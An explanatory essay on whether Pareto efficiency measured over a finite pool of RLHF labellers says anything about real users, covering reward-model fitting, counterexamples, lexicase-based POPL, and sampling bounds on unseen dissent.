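# Why Pareto efficiency over a finite labeller pool may mislead about real users

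## Pareto efficiency, labeller pools and users

A choice that affects several people is Pareto efficient if no available alternative is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The idea, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, has long been part of welfare economics and voting theory. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have adopted it because a single language model serves many people who disagree about what a good answer is.

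Developers cannot ask everyone their system will serve (the user population), so they ask labellers, who are people paid or asked to compare or rate AI outputs. The finite set of labellers whose judgements a developer uses is the pool, and most users are not in it. Any check of Pareto efficiency therefore covers only the pool, and a finding that a model is efficient "for people" strictly applies to a few dozen or a few thousand particular people. How much we can infer from it about other users depends on assumptions that are usually unstated.

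### How comparisons train and test a language model

After its first training on large amounts of text, a language model produces plausible continuations, which may not be useful answers. The best-known way to make its answers more useful is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an early and influential version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which they used to produce OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked alternative model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers to predict which of two a labeller would prefer. They then tuned the language model on some 31,000 prompts without human labels, pushing it towards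 answers that the reward model scored highly.

The fitting step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(y) is the reward of answer y, the probability that a labeller prefers y to y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, while an answer whose reward is higher by 1 is chosen about 73% of the time, and by 2 about 88%. Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, or equivalently minimising the sum of log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser))) over all comparisons. The tuning step then maximises the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this procedure assumes labellers are interchangeable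 and that, when two of them disagree, at least one of their choices is a noisy reading of a shared truth. If the labellers want different things, the fit still gives each answer a single reward, which resolves their disagreement in a way nobody decided on.

RLHF is now used alongside two other methods at this stage of training: imitation of example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Human preferences are now used largely to train style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and people are likely to differ on these.

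Labellers test models as well as train them. The main evidence for InstructGPT was that labellers preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when the InstructGPT version had only 1.3 billion parameters. Arena, a public platform, collects votes between pairs of models on a much larger scale, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns such votes into a ranking. According to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), the Arena data do not identify the voter, and one person may have voted many times. Such votes can show which model wins more often but not whether any particular person is better off with it.

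### Dominance and the Pareto set

Call the things under comparison candidates. They may be single answers, whole models, or policies (a policy is a model's rule for responding to prompts). One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good for every person and strictly better for at least one. A candidate is Pareto efficient, or nondominated, if no other candidate dominates it, and the Pareto set is the collection of all efficient candidates. Suppose three people rate three answers out of ten:

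| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | In the Pareto set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 7 | 7 | 6 | Yes |
| Answer B | 6 | 7 | 4 | No: A dominates it |
| Answer C | 10 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

B is not Pareto efficient, because Ana and Chloe prefer A and Ben is indifferent between the two. C is Pareto efficient, however much Ben and Chloe dislike it, because Ana prefers it to every other option.

Each comparison is between ratings in the same column, so multiplying all of Ana's ratings by a hundred would leave the Pareto set unchanged. Nobody has to decide whether the three points Ana gains from C outweigh the six that Ben loses. This is much of the appeal, since comparing one person's gains with another's is the hard part of judging any collective choice. Choosing B over A would make two people worse off and benefit nobody, so A would be preferred by a utilitarian, who adds up benefits, by an egalitarian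 who looks first to the worst-off person, and by a vote.

This is why Pareto efficiency is almost universally accepted. Every standard voting rule satisfies it in its usual setting, and Halpern and colleagues call a unanimous preference the strongest possible signal of consensus. The one well-known objection is valid but narrow. The economist Amartya Sen proved that a rule for collective choice cannot always respect both Pareto efficiency and a minimal set of individual rights. The conflict arises when people have preferences about one another's private affairs. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, aashishreddy reports that this theorem has been used against proposals to have AI systems fall back on rights wherever society disagrees.

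Pareto efficiency is too weak a requirement to rank A against C. In a cleaner example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everybody a benefit of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both are efficient. Adding up the benefits makes the responses equal, while multiplying the benefits, a rule known as Nash welfare, favours the first. Reaching either conclusion requires a principle from outside the Pareto standard.

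Efficiency also does not protect any particular person. Any candidate that maximises a weighted sum of everyone's benefits, with every weight above zero, is efficient, because a candidate that dominated it would have a higher sum. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure each person's benefit from a model against a baseline of choosing between two options at random. In their framework, the candidate with the highest sum can still leave a person whose preferences run against the weighted average worse off than choosing at random. They also derive training methods with explicit limits on harm to individuals, which would be unnecessary if efficiency guaranteed such limits.

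### Where the idea enters alignment

Pareto efficiency came into alignment through social choice theory, the mathematical study of turning many people's preferences into one decision. Researchers in this field state conditions, called axioms, that a good method should meet, and prove which methods meet them. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take Pareto efficiency as one of two foundational axioms for learning from preferences. The other is that raising an answer in someone's ranking should never make the system less likely to give it. They treat the evaluators as the population, so the two cannot differ. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) make efficiency a training target and learn a set of policies that are efficient on the preference data.

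Kim and colleagues credit RLHF with passing the test, and in an idealised form it does. Suppose the developer knows exactly what share of people prefers each answer to each other answer, and the reward model can assign any number to each answer. Halpern and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry fitting then ranks answers by their Borda scores, where an answer's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random rival. If everyone prefers y to y′, then anyone who ranks y′ above some third answer also ranks y above it. So y does at least as well as y′ against every third answer, and better when the two are compared directly. It therefore has a higher Borda score and receives a higher reward than y′, which matches the unanimous preference.

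### Standard reward fitting can reverse a unanimous preference

Real reward models do not have a free number for each answer. They have to score answers that no labeller has seen, so they compute the reward from features of the text with one set of parameters for everything. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest such case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that the guarantee then fails. For Bradley–Terry fitting, and for a broad family of similar methods, there are sets of answers and people such that everyone prefers one answer to another and the fitted reward ranks the two the wrong way round. In their construction two groups rank three main answers in opposite orders. Each answer also has a near-copy, and both groups prefer one of these copies to its original. The fitted reward puts the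 original first. Ge and colleagues let the method see every person's complete ranking, so neither noise nor a shortage of data is to blame. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a wrong parameter value in the printed proof and note that correcting it establishes the theorem.)

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give an example with a single person, who weighs two features at 0.5 and 1. There are three answers: P with features (1, 0), Q with (0, 0) and R with (−0.1, 0.1). The person's own scores for them are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so R beats Q. But if a Bradley–Terry reward is fitted with a weight vector of length 1, the best weights are roughly (1.00, 0.06), which give R a score of about −0.09, below Q. Because the length is fixed, the fit reduces its loss most by putting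 nearly all the weight on the first feature, which separates P widely from both Q and R. Q and R are so close together that reversing them adds very little loss. When several people disagree, the disagreement itself creates a similar limit, because a large gap in reward between two disputed answers incurs a heavy loss on the comparisons made by people who prefer the lower-scored one.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem persists for more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. Ge and colleagues avoid the problem with a voting-based rule that searches only among rankings that respect every unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy recover the guarantee for weighted-sum rewards if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and have equal length. They present this idealised condition as a reason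 to design datasets more carefully.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice, because these results are existence proofs built from cases chosen to fail, and developers often train the features along with the weights instead of holding them fixed. Nasipuri and colleagues compared methods on real preference data that recorded who gave each label. Their alternative produced 16% fewer violations than the ordinary weighted-sum fit on one dataset, but that figure counts reversed majorities as well as reversed unanimous preferences. Unanimity is also rare in large pools, as Hollender and Kraiczy remark, so a large pool offers few chances to violate Pareto efficiency. Still, a model trained on a pool's comparisons is not automatically efficient for that pool, so any claim that it is should be checked first.

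### From the pool to the users

Suppose someone has checked. The candidate is efficient by the pool's scores, and the developer would like to conclude something about users. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, casts alignment as exactly this kind of problem, a decision on behalf of a whole population from a finite sample of people and issues. Written out, the argument has four premises:

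1. The developer has measured the pool's preferences correctly.
2. The pool stands for the user population.
3. What is efficient for the pool is therefore efficient for the users.
4. Efficiency is informative about how well a candidate serves them.

The first premise requires more data than it seems to, because dominance is a claim about each person and testing it takes every labeller's view of the same candidates. Training data seldom include this. Halpern and colleagues describe feedback as a sparse set of comparisons from a small group of evaluators, so a model has to predict the labellers' missing judgements.

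Whether the second premise is intended depends on the labellers' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three. Labellers may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes, or hold some authority to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public. In the first role, a good labeller imitates the designers, so efficiency for the pool is at best efficiency for the company. The argument extends to users only if the pool represents the public, either as evidence of its views or as an authority, and Coyne holds that the claim to authority requires random or representative selection. Qiu's model draws its sample at random from the population itself.

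In practice, labeller pools have mostly been groups of hired contractors. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point in economic terms, arguing that a model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors optimises some implicit rule for combining their preferences rather than society's.

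The argument relies on the third premise to get from a fact about the labellers to a fact about users outside the pool. Even a perfectly random pool leaves out users who may rank A and B in the opposite order to everyone in it. The fourth premise would matter even if developers could question every user, because an answer can be efficient even when most people rate it badly. Answer C is efficient for Ana, Ben and Chloe with no sampling involved, and two of the three rate it 1 out of 10.

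## What carries over from labellers to everyone else when preferences are known exactly

Suppose the developer has every labeller's exact, complete and honest ranking of the candidates. Call the candidates that are efficient by the labellers' rankings the sample Pareto set, and those that would be efficient by everyone's rankings the population Pareto set. The third premise, that candidates efficient for the pool are also efficient for the users, is then a claim about how these two sets relate, and a short proof settles much of it.

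### Efficiency carries over if nobody is indifferent

Assume that preferences are strict, so that nobody regards two different candidates as equally good. Then every member of the sample Pareto set also belongs to the population Pareto set:

1. Let x be a candidate in the sample Pareto set, and let y be any other candidate.
2. Since y does not dominate x within the pool, the labellers do not all prefer y. None of them is indifferent, so at least one labeller prefers x to y.
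3. That labeller is also a member of the user population. So y is not at least as good as x for everyone in the population, and does not dominate x there.
4. This holds for every y, so x is in the population Pareto set.

With strict preferences, one candidate dominates another only if everyone prefers it, so adding people to the labeller pool can break dominance but never create it. Keeping only the candidates that are efficient for the labellers may therefore discard one that is efficient for the whole population, but it will never keep one that isn't.

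This guarantee is weak, because it means only that replacing x would leave at least one person worse off. A pool of one labeller is enough to get it. Whatever that labeller ranks first is efficient for them, and so for the whole population, however large.

Even so, the proof relies on two conditions that may fail. Step 3 holds only if the labellers count as users. If a company cares only about its customers, and its hired contractors are not among them, the one person who preferred x to y may no longer count, and y may dominate x among the customers. The list of candidates also has to stay the same, because a new model can dominate an old one even when the same people are asked.

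### Elimination does not carry over

Take three labellers, 997 other users and three candidates:

| | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 | Each of the other 997 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B | A | C |
| Second choice | B | A | B | B |
| Third choice | C | C | C | A |

All three labellers put C last, so A and B both dominate it and the developer discards it. A and B remain because two labellers prefer A and one prefers B. But among all 1,000 people, C is efficient too, because 997 of them rank it first. A is still efficient for the population because labellers 1 and 3 rank it first, even though 997 people rank it last. If the developer now chooses between A and B by a vote of the pool, A wins by two to one, but it would lose to C by 997 to 3 in a vote of everyone.

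In practice, a Pareto check is useful for narrowing the field by removing dominated options such as C, but the finding that C is dominated holds only for the three people in the pool. A is efficient for the whole population, though knowing this gives almost no information about how well A will serve the other 997 users.

The example is extreme. If the developer had drawn three people at random from these 1,000, the chance of getting exactly these three would have been about one in 166 million. But the Pareto standard doesn't require a random draw, and a developer who hires contractors hasn't made one. Without some assumption about how the labellers were chosen, their unanimous agreement puts no limit on how many other people disagree.

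### Ties break the guarantee

If preferences need not be strict, a candidate x can be in the sample Pareto set even though another candidate y dominates it in the population. Suppose every labeller is indifferent between x and y, and everyone outside the pool prefers y. Neither candidate dominates the other within the pool, but in the population y is at least as good for everyone and better for most people. For example, two answers might contain the same information, but the layout of one might make it unreadable for the screen-reading software that blind people use. A pool of sighted labellers could easily have no preference between them.

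The proof fails at step 2, where "nobody prefers y" no longer implies "somebody prefers x", but only if every labeller is indifferent between x and y. If x is in the sample Pareto set and no labeller prefers x to y, then every labeller finds y at least as good as x. If even one of them strictly preferred y, y would dominate x, so they must all be indifferent.

If the list of candidates is finite, at least one of the candidates that tie with x for every labeller, counting x itself, is efficient for the whole population. For any candidate outside this tied set, some labeller prefers x to it, and so prefers every member of the set to it. No outside candidate can therefore dominate a member in the population. Members may dominate one another, but not in a circle, so at least one is undominated. The labellers' rankings are not enough to tell which one.

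The same problem is known in engineering optimisation, where the objectives are quantities such as cost and weight. Hamada (2017), in *Simple Problems*, gives an example that can be restated with people. Two people have to agree on a number between 0 and 1. The first does not care which, and the second wants it as small as possible. Every number is efficient if only the first person counts, but only 0 is efficient once the second counts too. A weaker property does survive. A candidate is weakly efficient if no alternative is strictly better for everyone, and Hamada proved that adding people never shrinks the set of weakly efficient candidates, with or without ties. This is of little help to a developer, since one person who is indifferent to everything makes every candidate weakly efficient. Hamada also describes a class of problems in which the original guarantee holds in full, but its conditions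 include a single best solution for each objective, which rules out a labeller with two equal favourites.

Labellers often report ties when they can. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that on Arena, the median share of ties was 21.1% among pairs of models whose decisive votes were split nearly evenly. In a small test for *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared conversations in which two versions of an assistant handled the same question, and marked 39 of 96 pairs as equally good. If each labeller independently reported ties at that higher rate, three labellers would all report a tie on about 7% of pairs, and ten would do so on about one pair in 8,000. Real ties are not independent, because they cluster on pairs that are hard to tell apart. Still, I expect ties across the whole pool to matter mainly in very small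 pools, and on features that nobody in the pool has reason to care about.

The datasets that developers train on usually hide such ties. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that these datasets seldom let labellers record indifference, because a tie seems to carry no useful information. When a labeller has to pick one of two equally good answers, the dataset records a strict preference that the labeller doesn't have. The guarantee then formally applies, but it rests on a choice that the labeller might have made differently a minute later.

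### Group averages can change sides

So far, each objective has represented one person's preferences. Researchers can also compare candidates on the average scores of groups, such as age bands or countries. With group averages, the guarantee fails even when preferences are strict, because including an unseen member of a group changes an existing objective instead of adding a new one.

Suppose group 1 has ten members, two of whom are labellers. Both labellers give x a score of 8 and y a score of 6, while the other eight members give x a 4 and y a 6. Everyone in group 2 gives x a 5 and y a 7. By the labellers' averages, group 1 prefers x and group 2 prefers y, so x is efficient. But over all ten members, group 1's average for x is 4.8, which is below its average of 6 for y. Both groups then prefer y, so y dominates x. If efficiency is judged by individual preferences instead of group averages,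 x is still efficient, because the two labellers in group 1 prefer it.

Averaging also requires comparing ratings between people, which the Pareto standard avoids. Multiplying Ana's ratings by a hundred would now let her decide the average of any group she belonged to.

Group averages can hide people who lose, even when every member's score is known exactly. Suppose there are two groups of ten, and in each, replacing A with B makes six people better off by 1 and four people worse off by 1. Each group's average rises by 0.2, so B dominates A by group averages, but 8 of the 20 people (40%) are worse off. Smaller groups would reveal these losses only if they happened to separate the people who lose from those who gain.

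Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studied how much of this averages can hide. The setting is an A/B test, in which a company shows some users the old version of a product and others the new one. No user's response to both versions is on record, so the company learns two averages and never sees who gained or lost. If a share p of users is satisfied with A and a share q with B, the share who would be satisfied with A but not with B lies between

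max(0, p − q) and min(p, 1 − q).

If 70% of users are satisfied with version A and 75% with the new version, B, the switch could harm no one, or it could harm as many as 25% of users while another 30% gain. Kallus proved that these limits are the tightest possible without further information. Splitting users by known characteristics can narrow the range, but generally not to a single number. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) also notes that the analyst is still comparing two averages within each subgroup.

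Labellers who compare A with B directly provide better evidence than an A/B test, because each labeller reveals which one they prefer. Reporting only group averages discards that evidence.

How much this matters depends on how alike the members of a group are, and the evidence is mixed. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), named after the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's, tested models that predict how individual annotators label toxic content. Adding the annotators' sociodemographic groups did not significantly improve the predictions. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that the relevant groups vary by dataset. Race mattered in ratings of politeness, while individual taste may account for more of the variation elsewhere. Both results count against assuming that a demographic average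 describes the group's individual members, though neither is about choosing between chatbot answers.

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoided that assumption by estimating separate preferences for each of 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses. They calculated how each person would fare under three ways of combining the preferences: maximising total benefit, ordinary RLHF, and a rule equivalent to letting a randomly chosen person decide. All three left some people worse off than choosing a response at random would have. An analysis of group averages could have missed these people. The calculation relies on a simplified, 15-feature description of the responses, so the exact distribution warrants some caution.

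Objectives need not belong to people. Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles as the voters, so that one "voter" prefers the more helpful response and another the less toxic one. If one response is worse than another on every principle, it is also worse for any user, in the pool or not, who cares about all of those principles and nothing else. Eliminating it would be safe for those users. But the list of principles may be incomplete, just as a pool of people may be. A user who also cares about brevity might prefer the eliminated response.

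### Single labels as objectives

In Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues treat each labelled comparison as a separate objective. A candidate reward function or policy meets an objective if it ranks the two items the same way the labeller did. The aim is to find a set of reward functions or policies that suits the different groups of labellers, without using information about who belongs to which group.

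POPL addresses a problem described in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeller's choice but is missing from the model's input. Its example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on the pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly from this, but the students who need the money lose a great deal. POPL is meant to stop the larger group's labels from outweighing the smaller group's.

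It does this with lexicase selection, a procedure from evolutionary computation, the branch of computing that improves candidates by repeated selection and random change:

1. Start with a collection of random candidates.
2. Shuffle the labels into a random order.
3. Take the first label and remove every candidate that fails it. If all of them fail, ignore the label and keep them all.
4. Continue through the labels until one candidate is left or the labels run out. If several are left, pick one at random.
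5. Put the winner into a new collection, and repeat from step 2 with all the original candidates and a fresh shuffle until the new collection is full.
6. Make small random changes to the new candidates, and repeat the whole process for many generations.

Because the order changes each time, a label from a small group sometimes comes first, and candidates that fail it are eliminated no matter how many other labels they pass.

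La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues (2017) proved in *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and ε-lexicase selection* that the winner of each round is efficient among that round's candidates. If m dominates n, then m survives every step that n survives, so n can never be the only one left. The process therefore continues until it reaches an objective on which m does better, and n drops out there.

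The converse is false: an efficient candidate may have no chance of winning. La Cava and colleagues illustrate the procedure with five candidates and four tests, on which lower scores are better:

| Candidate | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 25% |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0% |
| R | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 33% |
| S | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 21% |
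| T | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 21% |

Q has the joint lowest average error, and no other candidate dominates it. But lexicase selection favours specialists over compromises, so it never selects Q. Q survives the first step only if test 2 comes first, and the next test then removes it, because S beats it on test 1, R on test 3 and P on test 4.

POPL's pass-or-fail labels soften this. If a shuffle happens to put all the labels that an efficient candidate passes at the front, only that candidate and any with an identical record will survive, so every efficient candidate that is present has some chance. The chance may be tiny, however, and a candidate has to keep winning to last. Shahbandegan and Dolson (2024), in *On the robustness of lexicase selection to contradictory objectives*, analysed an earlier experiment with 100 directly conflicting objectives, 512 candidates and 50,000 generations. On average,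 lexicase selection kept top performers for about 40 of the objectives, while a method that sorts candidates by dominance kept them for about 90. Their explanation is that a specialist survives a generation only if its own objective comes first in at least one round. With D objectives, S rounds per generation and G generations, the probability of surviving throughout is

(1 − (1 − 1/D)^S)^G.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used 1,000 candidates and 100 generations in their language-model experiment. With those settings, the formula gives a specialist an even chance of surviving when D is about 200. A group that supplied 0.5% of the labels would therefore have roughly an even chance of keeping a candidate that only its own labels favour. This is a worst case, since real groups agree on many comparisons, but it suggests that very small groups can lose the candidates they favour even when their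 labels are in the data.

### What the POPL theorem requires

The theoretical case for POPL is a theorem about groups whose members rank everything identically. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues argue that if the labels contain no noise, the best policy for any such group is Pareto efficient with respect to all the labels. They prove this by contradiction, starting from the fact that the group's best policy passes all of the group's own labels. If another policy dominated it, that policy would do at least as well on every label, including the group's, and so would have been the group's best policy instead.

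The argument assumes that each group has labelled the pairs on which it disagrees with others, which the theorem does not state. Suppose group 1 labels only the first pair of answers, group 2 labels only the second, and group 1 would have chosen the other answer in the second pair. The best policy for group 1 agrees with the first label but not the second. A policy that follows group 1 on the first pair and group 2 on the second agrees with both labels, so it dominates the policy that group 1 wants. This can happen without any labelling mistakes because the data do not include group 1's preference on the second pair.

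The paper's formal definition is also stricter than ordinary Pareto efficiency. It counts a policy as Pareto optimal only if the policy passes some label that every rival fails. This condition is sufficient for ordinary Pareto efficiency, because no rival can then be at least as good on every label, but it isn't necessary. If one policy passes labels 1 and 2, another passes 2 and 3, and a third passes 1 and 3, none dominates another, but none is the only one to pass a label, so none meets the paper's definition. Among all possible policies, the definition would exclude practically every one, since a policy with very slightly different probabilities passes the same labels. The proof makes sense only with the ordinary definition.

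Ties are also common at this level, because any two candidates that pass the same labels are tied on all of them. One more label can make one dominate the other. So a policy that is efficient on the current labels may not be efficient once more are collected, even from the same people.

### A test with two sets of instructions

The experiment closest to practical use involved a preference model based on LLaMA-2-7B, a small open language model from 2023. Labellers were instructed to choose the more helpful response in one part of the training data and the more harmless one in the other. The model was trained without information about which instruction applied to each label. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used lexicase selection to produce many versions of the model's final layer, sampled 100 of them and averaged their scores. They then tested the averaged reward function on jailbreaks, prompts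 designed to get a model to give a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the percentage of these prompts for which the reward function scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness is the percentage of ordinary prompts for which it scored the more helpful response higher.

| Method | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
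| Standard, all labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| POPL, average score | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL, cautious score | 15.0% | 65.7% |
| Categorical distributional preference learning, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

POPL cut the jailbreak rate from 25.1% to 17.6% but lowered helpfulness by about two percentage points. POPL's cautious version scores each response by the 10th percentile of its scores under the 100 reward functions, so a response needs to do reasonably well under nearly all of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proposed a method that predicts a range of scores for each response. A cautious version of that method did slightly better on both measures without searching for a Pareto set.

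These results are decent evidence that POPL can recover a conflict present in its labels. But the conflict was between two instructions that each supplied plenty of training data. The experiment did not include a group missing from the labels, and neither the theorem nor the selection procedure protects such a group. If some low-income students had rated the college chatbot, POPL might have kept a candidate that recommends the Pell Grant, and users could later have chosen it from the set. If none had, that candidate would fail the high-income students' labels and pass no others. Lexicase selection would then remove it, because an otherwise identical candidate that leaves out the grant would dominate it.

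## What unanimity in a sample shows about unseen people

Agreement among labellers is much better evidence about other users if the developer chose the labellers at random from the user population, giving every user the same chance of selection. The figures below assume this. Few real pools come close to it, so the figures are a best case.

### An upper bound on dissent

All n labellers prefer answer A to answer B. Call the fraction of users who prefer B the dissent share, d. If nobody is indifferent, a randomly drawn user prefers A with probability 1 − d, so n independent draws all prefer A with probability (1 − d)^n. When d is large this probability is tiny, and a unanimous pool would be a remarkable accident. The usual convention is to rule out any value of d that would have made the observed result less than 5% likely. The largest value left solves (1 − d)^n = 0.05, which gives

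d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to 3/n unless the pool is very small. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It applies to any event that could have happened but has not yet. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) list examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, such as a surgeon's perfect record or an airline that has never had a fatality.

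| Labellers, all preferring A | Upper bound on dissent share | Out of a billion users | Chance of missing a 5% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2% | 632 million | 86% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 259 million | 60% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 72 million | 13% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 million | 0.6% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 2 million | Practically zero |

The InstructGPT pool had 40 labellers. If 40 randomly chosen users all preferred A, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of users who prefer B would be 7.2%. In a system with a billion users, that allows for up to 72 million people who prefer B, though the true number may be far lower, or zero. The 95% means that if more than 7.2% of users preferred B, fewer than one in twenty random pools of 40 would unanimously prefer A.

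The last column of the table starts from the size of the minority. If 5% of users prefer B, a pool of 40 labellers will contain two such people on average, but it will contain none with probability 0.95^40, or about 0.13. The developer would need 59 labellers for a 95% chance of including at least one, and 299 if the minority were 1% of users.

No realistic pool can show that A dominates B for the whole population, since a single dissenter breaks dominance. If exactly one of a billion users prefers B, a random pool must include 950 million people to have a 95% chance of finding that user. Guarantees that carry over from a sample to a population usually allow some slack. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026) describes one for choosing k options to serve a population, which aims to ensure that no group large enough to deserve its own option unanimously prefers an option that was left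 out. A sample of roughly k/ε² people, up to logarithmic factors, is enough if the required group size rises by a fraction ε of the population. The equivalent for Pareto efficiency would be that at most a fraction ε of users prefer B. A sample can support that claim, but it is weaker than dominance.

Dominance also exaggerates small differences in evidence. If 39 labellers preferred A and one preferred B, the same method would give an upper bound of 11.3% instead of 7.2%. The developer would learn much the same about users from either result. But when the labellers are unanimous, A dominates B within the pool and the developer discards B, whereas with one dissenter both answers may be efficient.

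### When the bound is a poor estimate

Winkler and colleagues object to treating the rule of three as a summary of what is known. Their main example is a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule gives an upper bound of 1.8%, although the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. They instead began with a probability distribution centred on the old agent's risk and updated it on the 167 patients. Their estimate for the new agent was 0.022%, with a 5% chance that the risk exceeded 0.11%. They argue for reporting the whole distribution, because a deliberately cautious number can make a later calculation less cautious.

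With labellers, background knowledge could push the estimate up instead, because disagreement about which answer is better is common, while serious reactions to contrast agents are rare. An analyst might start out expecting 20% dissent, with as much confidence as ten earlier responses would justify. After 40 unanimous labellers, the analyst's average estimate would be 4%, with a 5% chance that the dissent share exceeded 9.3%. The 7.2% bound is therefore not necessarily the cautious figure. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on anyone's starting beliefs, but it applies only to a single comparison that the developer chose before seeing the results.

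### Testing many pairs

Finding a Pareto set means comparing every candidate with every other, so 45 candidates make 990 pairs. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, and on each of them 7.2% of users prefer B. A random pool of 40 labellers would still be unanimous on about 50 of the pairs. A developer who looked only at those 50 would see no sign of the users who prefer B.

The standard correction uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. To keep the total at 5% over 1,000 pairs, the developer can allow each pair a probability of only 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. The upper bound for a pool of 40 then becomes

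1 − 0.00005^(1/40) ≈ 22%.

This applies to every unanimous pair at once, even when the same 40 people judge all the pairs, because the union bound doesn't require the errors to be independent. The corrected figure is 9.4% with 100 labellers and 0.7% with 1,500.

The correction can be too severe. If the 1,000 pairs were all slight rewordings of one pair, people's preferences would barely change between them, and something close to 7.2% would be reasonable. But a developer who tests 1,000 different pairs and finds one unanimous result can't use the figure for a single test, even if the report mentions only that pair.

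### Testing within groups

A unanimous sample gives a much weaker bound on dissent within each group than on dissent overall. Suppose the developer draws five people at random from each of eight age bands, and all 40 prefer A. With only five people per band, the 95% upper bound on dissent in any one band is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. If the developer wants all eight bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, the union bound raises each of them to 64%. Lowering the bound for a single band to 7.2% takes 40 people in that band, or 320 across all eight.

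Drug safety specialists do the same calculation, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. They use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in trials, and they can apply it separately to age and gender subgroups. A trial large enough to be reassuring about patients in general may include very few patients over 80.

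The 7.2% bound on dissent across the whole population doesn't limit dissent within any one group. A group that makes up 5% of users, perhaps the blind users in the earlier screen-reader example, could unanimously prefer B without taking the total above 7.2%.

### More labels from the same people

Asking the same labellers more questions helps, but less than collecting the same number of labels from new people, because one person's labels tend to resemble each other. For example, someone who dislikes long answers will mark them down on every prompt.

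Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If k labellers each give m labels, and ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same person, then

effective sample size = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The effective sample size is the number of independent labels that would be as informative about an average as the labels collected. The actual number of labels divided by the effective sample size is called the design effect. If ρ, the correlation between labels from the same person, is 0, the effective sample size is the number of labels. If ρ is 1, each person's later labels add nothing to the first, and the effective sample size is the number of people. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* makes the same point about patients who share a doctor's practice.

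Suppose 40 labellers give 1,000 labels each and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9, so the 40,000 labels are worth about 396 independent ones. Spreading the same number of labels over more people makes a large difference:

| Labellers | Labels from each | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 100.9 | 396 |
| 400 | 100 | 10.9 | 3,670 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 1.9 | 21,053 |
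| 40,000 | 1 | 1 | 40,000 |

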